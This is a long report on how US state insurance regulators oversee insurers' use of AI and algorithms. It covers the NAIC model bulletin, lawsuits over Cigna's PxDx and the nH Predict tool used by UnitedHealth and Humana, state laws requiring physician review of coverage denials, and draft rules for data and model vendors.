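The drafters deleted the definition of "bias" but kept the word in five places. At a committee meeting on December 1, NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, objected that this created a standard with no basis in the statutes. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, proposed replacing "bias" with the statutory term, "unfair discrimination." His proposal would have answered NAMIC's objection, but it made regulators uncomfortable, as Hilton reported in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (2023). Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, suggested removing "bias" because regulators did not agree on what it meant. The committee kept the word without defining it, and Iowa abstained.

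### The legal basis and the definitions

The NAIC (2023) based the bulletin on five of its existing model acts. A commissioner who issues it fills in the citations to the state's own versions of those acts.

| NAIC model act | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| Unfair Trade Practices Act | An insurer's use of AI must not result in a practice the act prohibits |
| Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act | The usual standards for investigating and settling claims apply |
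| Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Act | An insurer's yearly report on its governance must cover AI that affects consumers |
| Property and Casualty Model Rating Law | Rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, whatever method produced them |
| Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law | The department can investigate how an insurer uses AI |

The bulletin has no legal force beyond that of these statutes, and their coverage is uneven. The rating law applies only to property and casualty insurance, so a department that objects to a life insurer's underwriting model must rely mainly on the ban on unfair trade practices.

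The bulletin defines an AI system to include any machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or other output influencing decisions. Read literally, this covers the generalized linear models (GLMs) that insurers have used for decades. Regulators were still hearing from actuarial organizations about GLMs and AI governance in July 2026, according to minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

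The bulletin's most important definition is of an "adverse consumer outcome," a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates standards the department already enforces. Proxy discrimination therefore counts only if state law forbids it, and regulators could not agree on how to treat proxy discrimination. Insurers designing their controls have to decide for themselves whether to look for proxies.

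### What an AIS Program contains

The department expects every licensed insurer to have a written AIS Program that covers governance, risk management controls and internal audit. Suppose a home insurer decides which policies to renew using a licensed model that scores roofs from aerial photographs. Senior managers who answer to the board would be responsible for the program. The insurer would set procedures for each stage of the model's life, from acquisition to retirement. It might also form a committee of underwriters, actuaries, data scientists and lawyers to oversee the program.

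The risk controls deal with the model itself. The insurer would enter it in an inventory, describe its purpose and document the origin and quality of its data. It would validate the model, for instance by comparing the scores with inspectors' reports, and monitor it for drift, which could occur if a new roofing material became common. The insurer should also notify affected customers that it uses AI and give them an "appropriate" level of information. New York's letters are more demanding, since they entitle a customer to the specific reasons for an adverse decision.

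Before buying the model, the insurer should check that decisions based on it would meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. Its contract with the vendor should include audit rights and a promise to cooperate with regulators, "where appropriate and available." NAMIC had warned that many vendors might resist audit clauses and that auditing every vendor would be extremely costly. The quoted qualification gives an insurer an excuse if the vendor refuses, although the insurer remains legally responsible for its decisions.

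The controls should be proportionate to the risk to consumers. The insurer assesses that risk by considering the type of decision, the potential harm, how much humans are involved, how well it can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on third parties. Losing home insurance is serious, so the roof model would need stronger controls than a program that sorts incoming mail. But because the insurer makes the assessment, it may underestimate a risk and have weak controls until an examiner disagrees.

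### What the bulletin encourages but does not require

The drafters chose verbs of very different strength for different parts of the text.

| Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "must comply" | Existing insurance law |
| "are expected to" | Having a written AIS Program |
| "should address" | Risk controls, including validation, drift and "bias analysis and minimization" in data practices |
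| "should consider addressing" | Details of governance, including methods for detecting unfair discrimination in predictive models |
| "encourages" | Testing models and their outcomes for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination |

The bulletin's wording is weakest on testing for discrimination. It sets no method, threshold or schedule for this testing, and it does not require insurers to estimate customers' race. An insurer could carefully validate the roof model's accuracy without ever checking whether the model causes Black homeowners to lose their insurance more often than others.

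The bulletin closes by stating that insurers may show compliance with the law in ways other than those it describes, and that its goal is not to prescribe specific practices or documents. *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025), from the law firm Quarles, nevertheless calls the bulletin "prescriptive" and says insurers "must" have a written program. That overstates the law but may be sound advice, because an insurance department can ask about an insurer's AI whether or not the insurer has a program.

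In an investigation of the roof model, examiners could request the written program and evidence that the insurer follows it, the inventory entry, and details of the model's data and validation. They could also request the vendor's contract and the insurer's checks on the vendor. An insurer without these records would struggle to show that its decisions were not arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, though lacking them would not in itself break the law. Little enforcement was visible by spring 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*.

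### Fast adoption, then almost none

The latest available map from the NAIC (2026), dated May 1, 2026, gives the date each jurisdiction issued its version. Adoption slowed by about half in the second period below and then nearly stopped.

| Period | New adoptions | Average per month | Total at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 4, 2023, to April 30, 2024 | 11 | 2.2 | 11 |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 13 | 1.1 | 24 |
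| May 2025 to April 2026 | 1 | 0.1 | 25 |

In March 2025, Wisconsin became the 24th jurisdiction to adopt the bulletin, and only Hawaii has followed, in December 2025. North Dakota was working on a version in September 2025 but was not on the May 2026 list of adopters, even though its commissioner had led the group that wrote the 2020 principles and was the NAIC's president in 2025.

The early adoptions show that a bulletin can spread faster than a model act. The first 24 took less than 16 months, whereas NCOIL's model act on credit scores took about three and a half years to reach 27 states. But NCOIL's act became binding law in those states. Adoptions of the bulletin may have slowed because the commissioners who wanted it had already issued it. The NAIC has little leverage over the others, since its accreditation standards focus on solvency.

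None of the four most populous states has adopted the bulletin. The NAIC lists three of them, along with Colorado, as having their own rules or guidance:

- **California** has a June 2022 bulletin about allegations of racial bias and unfair discrimination in marketing, rating, underwriting and claims.
- **Texas** has a bulletin from September 2020, more than three years older than the NAIC's. The state's 1993 restriction on using NAIC models may be one reason the department has not replaced it.
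- **New York** has Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024.

Florida, the fourth, is among the 22 states that have neither the model bulletin nor a substitute that the NAIC recognizes, as are Ohio and Georgia. These states' general laws on rates, claims and trade practices still apply to AI, and the bulletin would not have changed them. But their insurance departments have not told insurers to expect questions about a written AI program. A national insurer probably has such a program anyway because Pennsylvania, Illinois and other large states expect one, but a company that sells only in Georgia may not.

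### The same text over different laws

States that adopted the bulletin changed little. Quarles found "little to no material changes" in the first 24 versions, although an NAIC official said in April 2026 that states had adopted it "in full or in part." Wisconsin's version has the same expectations about compliance, development and use, and the same kinds of document requests. Delaware's, issued six weeks earlier, reiterates the department's authority to obtain records on AI during market conduct examinations, according to InsureReinsure (2025), but the NAIC's template already covers that authority. Virginia issued its version as an administrative letter, Washington as a "technical assistance advisory" and Hawaii as a memorandum.

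The statutes that the bulletin relies on differ much more between states than its text does, so states that agree on how an insurer should supervise a model can still disagree about what the model may do. Massachusetts and Pennsylvania have both adopted the bulletin, for example, but Massachusetts bars insurers from using credit information to set car insurance rates and Pennsylvania allows them to consider it. If an insurer uses the same credit-based pricing model in both states, the customers it charges more suffer an adverse consumer outcome in Massachusetts but not necessarily in Pennsylvania.

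### Process without outcomes

Birnbaum filed 58 of the 202 pages of comments on the first draft. He argued that guidance about process would not help regulators find or stop unfair discrimination, because "you can't evaluate something unless you measure it." He wanted regulators to start from the outcomes they wanted, require insurers to test for them, and build governance around the results. In 2025, he told Hilton that the bulletin's key message to insurers was "obey the law," with no explanation of how.

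Peter Kochenburger, a visiting law professor at Southern University and an NAIC consumer representative, complained in December 2023 that more than three years after the principles, regulators were no closer to specific requirements that would protect consumers.

In its announcement of the bulletin, the NAIC (2023) said that revisions after the comments had included a shift in focus toward outcomes. But the bulletin defines an adverse outcome as one that violates existing standards, so the revised text still doesn't specify anything for an insurer to measure. Birrane defended the bulletin more candidly, calling it a consensus document and "not the last word, just the next word," and pointed to more detailed guidance on accelerated underwriting that the NAIC produced in 2024. Ommen argues that a focus on governance helps regulators learn what insurers are doing before they decide on further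 rules. Insurers were mostly satisfied with the draft, and their main complaint was that it already went too far on bias and vendors.

Critics also see industry influence. Birnbaum noted that Birrane had come from the law firm DLA Piper and returned there after four years as commissioner to lead its insurance regulatory practice. Birrane told Hilton that she had not taken the job to enhance her practice and had stayed two years longer than planned because she believed in the work. The dispute over the word "bias" supports her account of a real split among regulators.

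Colorado's stalled test also suggests that she was right about how hard it is to reach agreement. However, New York does ask insurers to assess their models for discrimination, in a letter that is no more binding than the bulletin. The NAIC was therefore held back less by the bulletin's legal form than by the need for a text that many commissioners would sign.

*NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the NAIC had begun to discuss which parts of an insurer's operations could show compliance with the bulletin. One proposal is a "model card" that describes how a system works, what data it uses and what risks it poses. Regulators are also developing a four-level classification of AI systems, from low to unacceptable risk. Cole and colleagues suggest adding measurable benchmarks to the guidance and an AI supplement to insurers' annual statements.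 The supplement would show changes in AI use from year to year, instead of only when an examiner asks.

### The debate over a model law

The NAIC's working group on AI reopened the question of legislation on May 12, 2025, with an *AI Request for Information* (2025). It asked whether existing laws were sufficient, whether a model law should cover all types of insurance at once, whether requirements should vary with an insurer's size, and whether the same law should cover vendors. It also invited comments on three proposed pillars: governance, transparency and accountability.

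The group received 33 comment letters and held a public session in August, which Mayer Brown (2025) summarized. Supporters of a law wanted uniform rules, stronger consumer protection and coverage of vendors. Consumer representatives asked for a fourth pillar devoted to consumer protection. Many others thought a law was premature, or unnecessary given the bulletin and existing statutes, and doubted that any law could stay current for long. Because the working group had limited capacity, several urged it to first finish its questionnaire for examining insurers' AI.

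NCOIL made the obsolescence argument too, writing to the NAIC in June 2025 that legislation might struggle to keep pace with AI. In July, an NCOIL committee introduced a model act requiring a qualified human to make any decision to deny a claim. Four insurance trade associations opposed it in their *Joint Industry Letter on NCOIL AI Model Law* (2025), quoting NCOIL's warning and adding that existing "technology-neutral" law was robust.

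Rules tied to a particular technique may well become outdated, but a legislature could make the AIS Program mandatory without naming any type of model. Colorado has had a binding governance rule since 2023, and its main amendment so far extended the rule to more types of insurance.

Regulators were divided over a model law at their September 29, 2025 meeting, according to minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, wanted a model law or regulation that would start with disclosures to consumers but go further. He argued that other state and federal bodies would otherwise step in. Ommen called a model law premature, though he did not rule out the need for legal action, and wanted to learn more from the questionnaire first. *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Kochenburger's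 reply that one could make the same argument about AI "indefinitely, because it's changing so quickly."

The regulator representing North Dakota wanted an analysis of what a model law could add to the bulletin. Vermont's said that her department could already write disclosure rules under a general statute, but that having a model law to refer to would make this easier. Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania, who chaired the group, mentioned a law limited to health insurance as another option. The group decided to survey its members about transparency.

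The working group spent four hours on the questionnaire at its December 2025 meeting, and a trial in 12 states was still under way in August 2026. As of early December 2026, the NAIC does not appear to have decided whether to draft a model law.

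## Health insurers' coverage decisions and the state laws that followed, 2023 to 2026

Patients get a letter when their insurer refuses to pay for a medical test, whereas few drivers know what a different pricing model would have charged them. In 2023, journalists and lawyers began to publicize refusals in which software seemed to have replaced a doctor's judgment. California passed a law in response in 2024. At least four other states followed in 2025, when Colorado still had no test for life insurers' underwriting.

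Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary, and it can take place before, during or after treatment. In prior authorization, one form of this review, the patient's doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment.

### Cigna's list of tests and diagnoses

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, described PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), a system that Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and software compared each claim with the list after the patient had received the care. If the procedure did not match the diagnosis, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

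Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

An ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay until PxDx lowered the cost of denying claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save $2.4 million, and the company added the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

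Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but would not elaborate. In its answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm." By the reporters' account, PxDx is much simpler than the pricing models that insurance departments struggle to review, and an official could have understood it quickly.

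Patients filed that class action in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, weakened it considerably. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and that three of the six plaintiffs had received none. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found that Cigna had not used PxDx on their claims.

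The other three plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its duty to them under federal benefits law, and two of them can also sue under California's unfair competition law, according to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025). Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) that the judge let these claims proceed because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that gives a trial date of November 30, 2027.

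### nH Predict and the length of a nursing home stay

The suits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient who has left the hospital will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. It compares the patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients. In July 2019, the contractor naviHealth began using the model for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

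Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 and Humana a month later. They allege that both companies relied on the same predictive tool to end coverage early, against the advice of patients' doctors, and that Humana's staff faced discipline or dismissal if they departed from its predictions.

Both companies say that physicians make every denial. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a two-level process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next review.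 Even on this account, the tool could affect coverage, because care can be denied at each review and the tool's prediction helps determine when the review happens.

Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" in the parties' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025).

The best public evidence against UnitedHealth comes from a U.S. Senate investigation published in October 2024. It found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so the increase does not show whether the software caused it.

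No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. The rulings so far mostly concern which claims federal Medicare law bars, since it displaces most state law on these plans. In February 2025, the judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed all but two contract claims. Those could proceed because the company had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and a court can check whether it kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have paid for.

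In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky used similar reasoning in the Humana case (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). The plaintiffs say they paid premiums for an individual assessment and did not get one. They could prove this without showing that any particular denial was wrong. Four claims against Humana are proceeding, including one for fraud. Both rulings depend heavily on what the insurers told their customers, so an insurer could protect itself from similar suits by promising less.

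The suits are already giving plaintiffs access to company records that state insurance departments had not made public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to January 2017 on how nH Predict works, what its developers intended, how much the company expected to save on this kind of care, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code and the underlying data. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the public will not see these documents at this stage.

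Neither case is close to a verdict. In September 2026, the Minnesota court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026). The company wanted to add a filed-rate defense, which generally bars suits that would have a court second-guess a price filed with a regulator. In the Humana case, an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky allows arguments over class certification to continue until April 2027.

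### California's SB 1120

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025. Under the act, an insurer's software may compare a doctor's request, such as one for an MRI scan, with clinical guidelines and approve it, but may not deny, delay or modify it on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. This reviewer must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

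The statute also requires the software to take into account the patient's own clinical information. The software may not discriminate unlawfully or base its determination solely on data about a group. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and keep it open to state inspection. The Department of Managed Health Care enforces these rules for most of the state's health plans, and the Department of Insurance enforces them for the rest.

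SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool," so Cigna could not avoid it by showing that PxDx is only a list. Signing denials in batches without opening the files would violate the duty to consider each patient's history. However, the ban applies only to decisions about medical necessity. Cigna denied the claim of one plaintiff in the suit against it because of a "missing or invalid" procedure code, and software may still deny claims for that kind of reason.

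California already had SB 1120's central requirement, that only a licensed physician or a competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The Cigna plaintiffs rely on that older rule. Many other states also required a doctor's review when Cigna was using PxDx. SB 1120 added an explicit ban on denials by software, described more fully what the reviewer must consider, and gave the state the right to inspect the tool.

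### At least five states, with different wording

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025, so at least five states now have such a law. Colorado's narrower rule on health insurers' denials applies only when outside data are involved. The five laws combine three kinds of rules.

| Type of rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Human decision | In Arizona, a medical director must personally review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent judgment |
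| Disclosure | In Nebraska, insurers must tell the state, doctors and patients that they use AI in these reviews; in Maryland, they report to the state on its use in denials |
| Audit access | In Texas, the insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time |

Nebraska and Texas differ most on how far software may influence a denial. In Nebraska, an AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care. Nearly the same word weakened the model act on credit scores, and an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature supplies a second basis.

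Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly," and its definition of these systems includes those that only recommend one. A Texas insurer whose doctors routinely accept a program's recommendations therefore faces much greater legal risk. Arizona's legislators avoided defining AI by regulating the doctor's review, regardless of what produced the recommendation.

### Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

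PxDx shows that a human decision may involve very little review. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, so a law that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. Maryland's insurance regulators told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's existing law. An insurance department needs records of how long reviewers spend on each case and which files they open to enforce that standard. Cigna had figures on its doctors' speed, which it sent them in monthly scorecards.

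Having a doctor read the patient's records does not guarantee a better decision. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his records and upheld the denial because they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test had just found one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test. This is only one case, but it suggests that the reviewer's independence may matter more than whether software was involved.

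Appeals provide broader evidence, but they don't establish how often refusals were mistaken overall. In 2023, the chair of a House committee wrote that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization and won about 80% of those appeals, ProPublica reported. That is about 16 successful appeals for every 100 refusals. The share of all refusals that were mistaken would be about 16% if the refusals patients didn't appeal were all correct, and about 80% if those were mistaken as often as the ones they did appeal.

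The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict has the same problem. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that posts repeating the figure were circulating again in September 2026. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal, which provides little information about the much larger number that nobody appealed. PBS News Hour cited 2021 federal data showing that patients appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials.

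High reversal rates show that many initial decisions fail when reexamined, but not whether a person or a program caused the mistake. A better test would compare denials and reversals before and after a state began to require human review, preferably with a neighboring state as a control. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Maryland's reports could eventually help, because they link denials to the use of AI.

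### The patients whom state law cannot reach

Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan. These self-funded plans fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) of 1974. ERISA lets states regulate the insurance that an employer buys, but it bars them from treating a self-funded plan as an insurer. Two people with Cigna cards may therefore have different rights when software flags their claims, depending on whether their employers buy insurance or fund their own plans.

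States have even less power over Medicare Advantage. Federal standards displace state laws on these plans, except for licensing and solvency rules. In July 2026, a federal appeals court held that the federal standards also block state-law claims about how UnitedHealth markets the plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). SB 1120 would therefore not protect a Californian in the same position as the patients suing over nH Predict.

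By a rough calculation, state laws on insurers could not protect about 42% of insured Americans even if all fifty states passed them. The health research group KFF estimated that 63% of workers with employer coverage were in self-funded plans in 2024. If the same share applies to their families, that is about 97 million of the roughly 154 million people under 65 with employer coverage. Medicare Advantage had about 33 million members, which brings the total to some 130 million of about 310 million insured Americans. The estimate is slightly high, because states can regulate some self-funded plans for public employees. It does not include people with state-regulated coverage in states that have not passed such laws.

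Federal rules fill part of the gap. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and the Medicare agency has told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage. Federal rules also require self-funded plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a medical denial, but few patients appeal.

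California's law took effect 21 months after the report on PxDx, a short time compared with Colorado's five years of work on a discrimination test. California's legislators had an easier task because they could require a doctor's decision without agreeing on a statistical definition of fairness. But by the time reporters obtained Cigna's internal records, the company had used PxDx for more than a decade in states that already required a doctor's review.

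## Oversight of companies that sell data and models to insurers, 2024 to 2026

Competing insurers often depend on the same supplier. Patients suing UnitedHealth and Humana allege that both used the nH Predict algorithm to cut nursing home stays short. Car and home insurers buy credit-based scores, driving data and aerial photo analysis from outside companies, and insurers of every kind are building tools on language models from a few technology firms. State insurance departments license the insurers but usually have no direct authority over the suppliers. Instead, they hold each insurer responsible for what it buys. The NAIC's model bulletin tells insurers to seek audit rights from vendors, but an insurer may still know little about how a product works.

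### One roof score, 200 filings

Suppose a company called Gablecrest scores the condition of roofs from aerial photographs, and ten home insurers each use its score to set prices in twenty states. If each insurer files its rates separately in each state, officials receive 200 filings that rely on the same model. How much they learn about the model depends on the state.

In Pennsylvania, the score would appear in the insurers' own filings. Michael McKenney of the state's insurance department said in August 2026 that insurers do not have access to the details of vendors' data and models, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). If a reviewer asked why Gablecrest marks down roofs shaded by trees, the insurer might not know. The department has about 7,000 property and casualty rate filings to handle.

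In Iowa, Gablecrest could file the model directly by registering as an advisory organization, a category meant for companies that pool insurers' claims data. Arizona recently created a similar category for data and model vendors. Other states let an unlicensed vendor submit an informational filing through SERFF, the electronic system that states share for rate filings. Illinois had no rate law as of 2024, so its officials might not receive any filing.

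States also classify the same use of a score differently. An insurance group might use Gablecrest's score to decide which of its companies, each with its own prices, will insure a customer. A Nevada regulator said his state treats that decision as rating, while an Oregon regulator said it can be part of underwriting. The score could therefore be subject to rate review in one state but not in another.

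Trade secrecy adds to these differences. Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, said that states do not consistently protect the proprietary information vendors send them. Gablecrest would therefore have good reason to send its full documentation to one department and only a summary to another. Klarkowski also said that NAMIC's members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. She and McKenney may both be right, because an insurer can be satisfied with evidence that a score predicts claims, while a regulator also needs to know what goes into the score.

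### The older model: advisory organizations

States have long licensed one kind of outside supplier, the advisory organization, which grew out of the rating bureaus through which insurers once set prices jointly. Advisory organizations collect claims data from many insurers and file estimates of expected claims costs, to which each insurer adds its own expenses and profit. The best known is ISO, part of the data company Verisk. A state insurance department can examine an advisory organization directly, and can review its estimate once for all the insurers that adopt it.

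A vendor like Gablecrest fits the advisory organization category poorly. It may use no claims data from insurers, and it keeps its method secret from the insurers that buy its score. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said vendors in numerous states file as advisory organizations although they are not. He had to deny or revoke their registrations, make them withdraw, or find an alternative. If he removed them, his department would lose direct access to their models, but keeping them registered stretches the meaning of the law.

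The NAIC's working definition of a third party, adopted in September 2025, excludes advisory organizations because they already need a license and are subject to examination. NOLHGA (2025), the national organization of life and health guaranty associations, notes that this definition is much more detailed than the one in the model bulletin, which covers essentially any organization other than the insurer.

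### Florida's review of hurricane models

Florida examines vendors' models without licensing the vendors. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 caused far larger losses than insurers had expected from past claims, so they turned to computer models that simulate many thousands of years of storms. The companies that built these models kept the details secret. In 1995, the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to judge the models. Its twelve members include actuaries, a statistician, a meteorologist, a computer scientist, a structural engineer and the state's insurance consumer advocate.

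The commission publishes standards for a model's meteorology, statistics, damage estimates, actuarial methods and software. A modeling company submits evidence that its model meets them, and a team of specialists then visits to inspect the company's confidential code and data. The commission questions the company at a meeting, closing the parts that involve trade secrets, and votes on whether to accept the model. Acceptance expires, so the company has to submit the model for review again.

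State law requires home insurers to base the hurricane portion of a rate filing on methods or models that the commission has voted to accept. A modeling company can refuse to take part, but its customers then cannot use its model to justify their Florida rates. One expert review serves every insurer in the state. Florida also paid for a public hurricane model, built at Florida International University, which officials can compare with the commercial ones.

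This approach would be harder to apply to roof or driving scores. The commission reviews only a few hurricane models, whereas insurers buy many kinds of scores that vendors may update often. The commission also judges whether a model estimates losses reliably, not whether it disadvantages a protected group, so its members have not had to settle the commissioners' disagreement over the model bulletin.

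### From required registration to a voluntary registry

In 2024, the NAIC set up a group to study third-party data and models. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote its first draft framework, according to NAIC (2025) minutes, and the group released it for comment on December 9, 2025. The NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) would have required a vendor to register before any insurer could use its product in a function that directly affects consumers.

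The group received 23 comment letters and discussed them in February 2026. Silverstein (2026), in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*, reports that commenters questioned whether departments had legal authority to regulate vendors, whether trade secrets would be safe, and whether terms such as "data" and "model" were too broad. Life insurers wanted a voluntary scheme that left out data vendors, according to the letters collected by the NAIC (2026). In March, regulators said they wanted transparency rather than a full licensing system, but still expected to keep registration. They agreed to build a registry focused on governance and to start with pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

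The group released a much narrower draft on July 8, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026).

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Types of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Functions | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Required before insurers may use the product | Voluntary, in a registry run by the NAIC |
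| Review of the vendor's governance | A regulator or committee, not yet chosen, would approve it | No approval stage |
| Filing the model | When a state asks, based on risk | Whenever an insurer uses it, in the insurer's filing or the vendor's own |

The group excluded tools such as nH Predict when it dropped claims and utilization review. But its chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, said later phases might cover other functions.

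The group hoped to have the framework ready for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting. Instead, Lapham released another version, dated November 4, at the group's November 16 meeting. Comments are due by December 30, 2026, according to the NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*, so the states will enter 2027 without an agreed framework.

### What regulators could ask for under the July draft

A vendor that registered would describe its ownership, responsible officers and controls, and the controls would have to be consistent with the NAIC's AI principles and model bulletin. The vendor would document each model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. It would also document the accuracy, completeness and origin of its data, and explain how consumers can see and correct their records. Finally, it would list the insurers that had bought each product and agree to answer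 regulators' questions by set deadlines.

If a regulator asked, Gablecrest would have to provide its validation results, change logs, audit trails and "any fairness/bias testing results." The draft does not require Gablecrest to run fairness or bias tests, so there might be no such results to provide. Once a year, a senior leader with technical expertise would attest that the company's controls work and that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. Gablecrest would report material changes as they occurred.

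Insurers would keep all their existing duties, including checking that the score suits their own customers, validating and monitoring it, and securing contractual access to the information that they and their regulators need. A vendor's registration would not excuse an insurer's unlawful prices.

The draft is inconsistent about filing. It says the framework "does not change any state's requirements" for filing data and models, but also that an insurer or vendor "must" file any third-party model an insurer uses. This matters mainly in states that don't already require such filings, where the insurance department would need authority under state law because an NAIC framework cannot create the duty by itself.

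### How voluntary is it?

Insurers and vendors doubted that registration would be voluntary in practice. If a vendor failed to provide information, a state could bar insurers from using its product there. As worded, this applies to unregistered vendors too, so a vendor could decline to register but could not safely ignore a regulator's questions. The threat can be effective. In minutes from August 2025, the NAIC (2025) recorded that regulators had drafted a bulletin barring insurers from using one vendor and received the missing information soon afterward.

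At a meeting in August 2026, Kristen Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association argued that insurers should not lose a valuable tool because a vendor chooses not to disclose proprietary information. Accepting that argument would remove regulators' main source of leverage. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which sells property analytics, made a more modest request. He wanted a threshold for how serious a failure must be, written notice, and time to correct the problem before a ban. These safeguards would protect insurers from losing a model over a missed deadline without letting the vendor keep the model secret from officials.

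The vendors' most convincing objection was to the annual attestation. A company that sells a credit score cannot know every way its customers use it, and may not learn that one has used it for a purpose a state forbids. Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, replied that vendors have many staff, which the states lack, and should sign off on what they have built. Rehor agreed that vendors should attest to the product they license, but not to how an insurer implements it. Verisk's representative proposed that vendors instead certify that they had reviewed their products in conjunction with applicable laws, which would commit them to much less.

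The dispute over confidentiality is harder to resolve within the NAIC. The NAIC is not subject to open-records laws, but states that receive documents from the registry must follow their own. The NAIC would therefore share confidential material only with states that have the legal power to protect it. This would better protect vendors' information, but a state with a strong open-records law might see less of a model than other states do, and some states would need new statutes to get full access.

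Making registration voluntary reduced the burden on vendors, but it may also have made taking part riskier because their documents might not stay confidential. Insurers' documents are often protected because a department obtains them through its power to examine companies. The law firm Carlton Fields reports a concern that voluntary registration could fall outside that power and therefore lack the same protection.

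NAMIC argued that the framework would duplicate insurers' duties and states' filing rules. It also noted that another NAIC group, which works on market conduct, was discussing vendor oversight. Chou asked NAMIC to list the specific duplications. Mary Block of Vermont said the project had begun because vendors and insurers complained about the lack of a uniform system.

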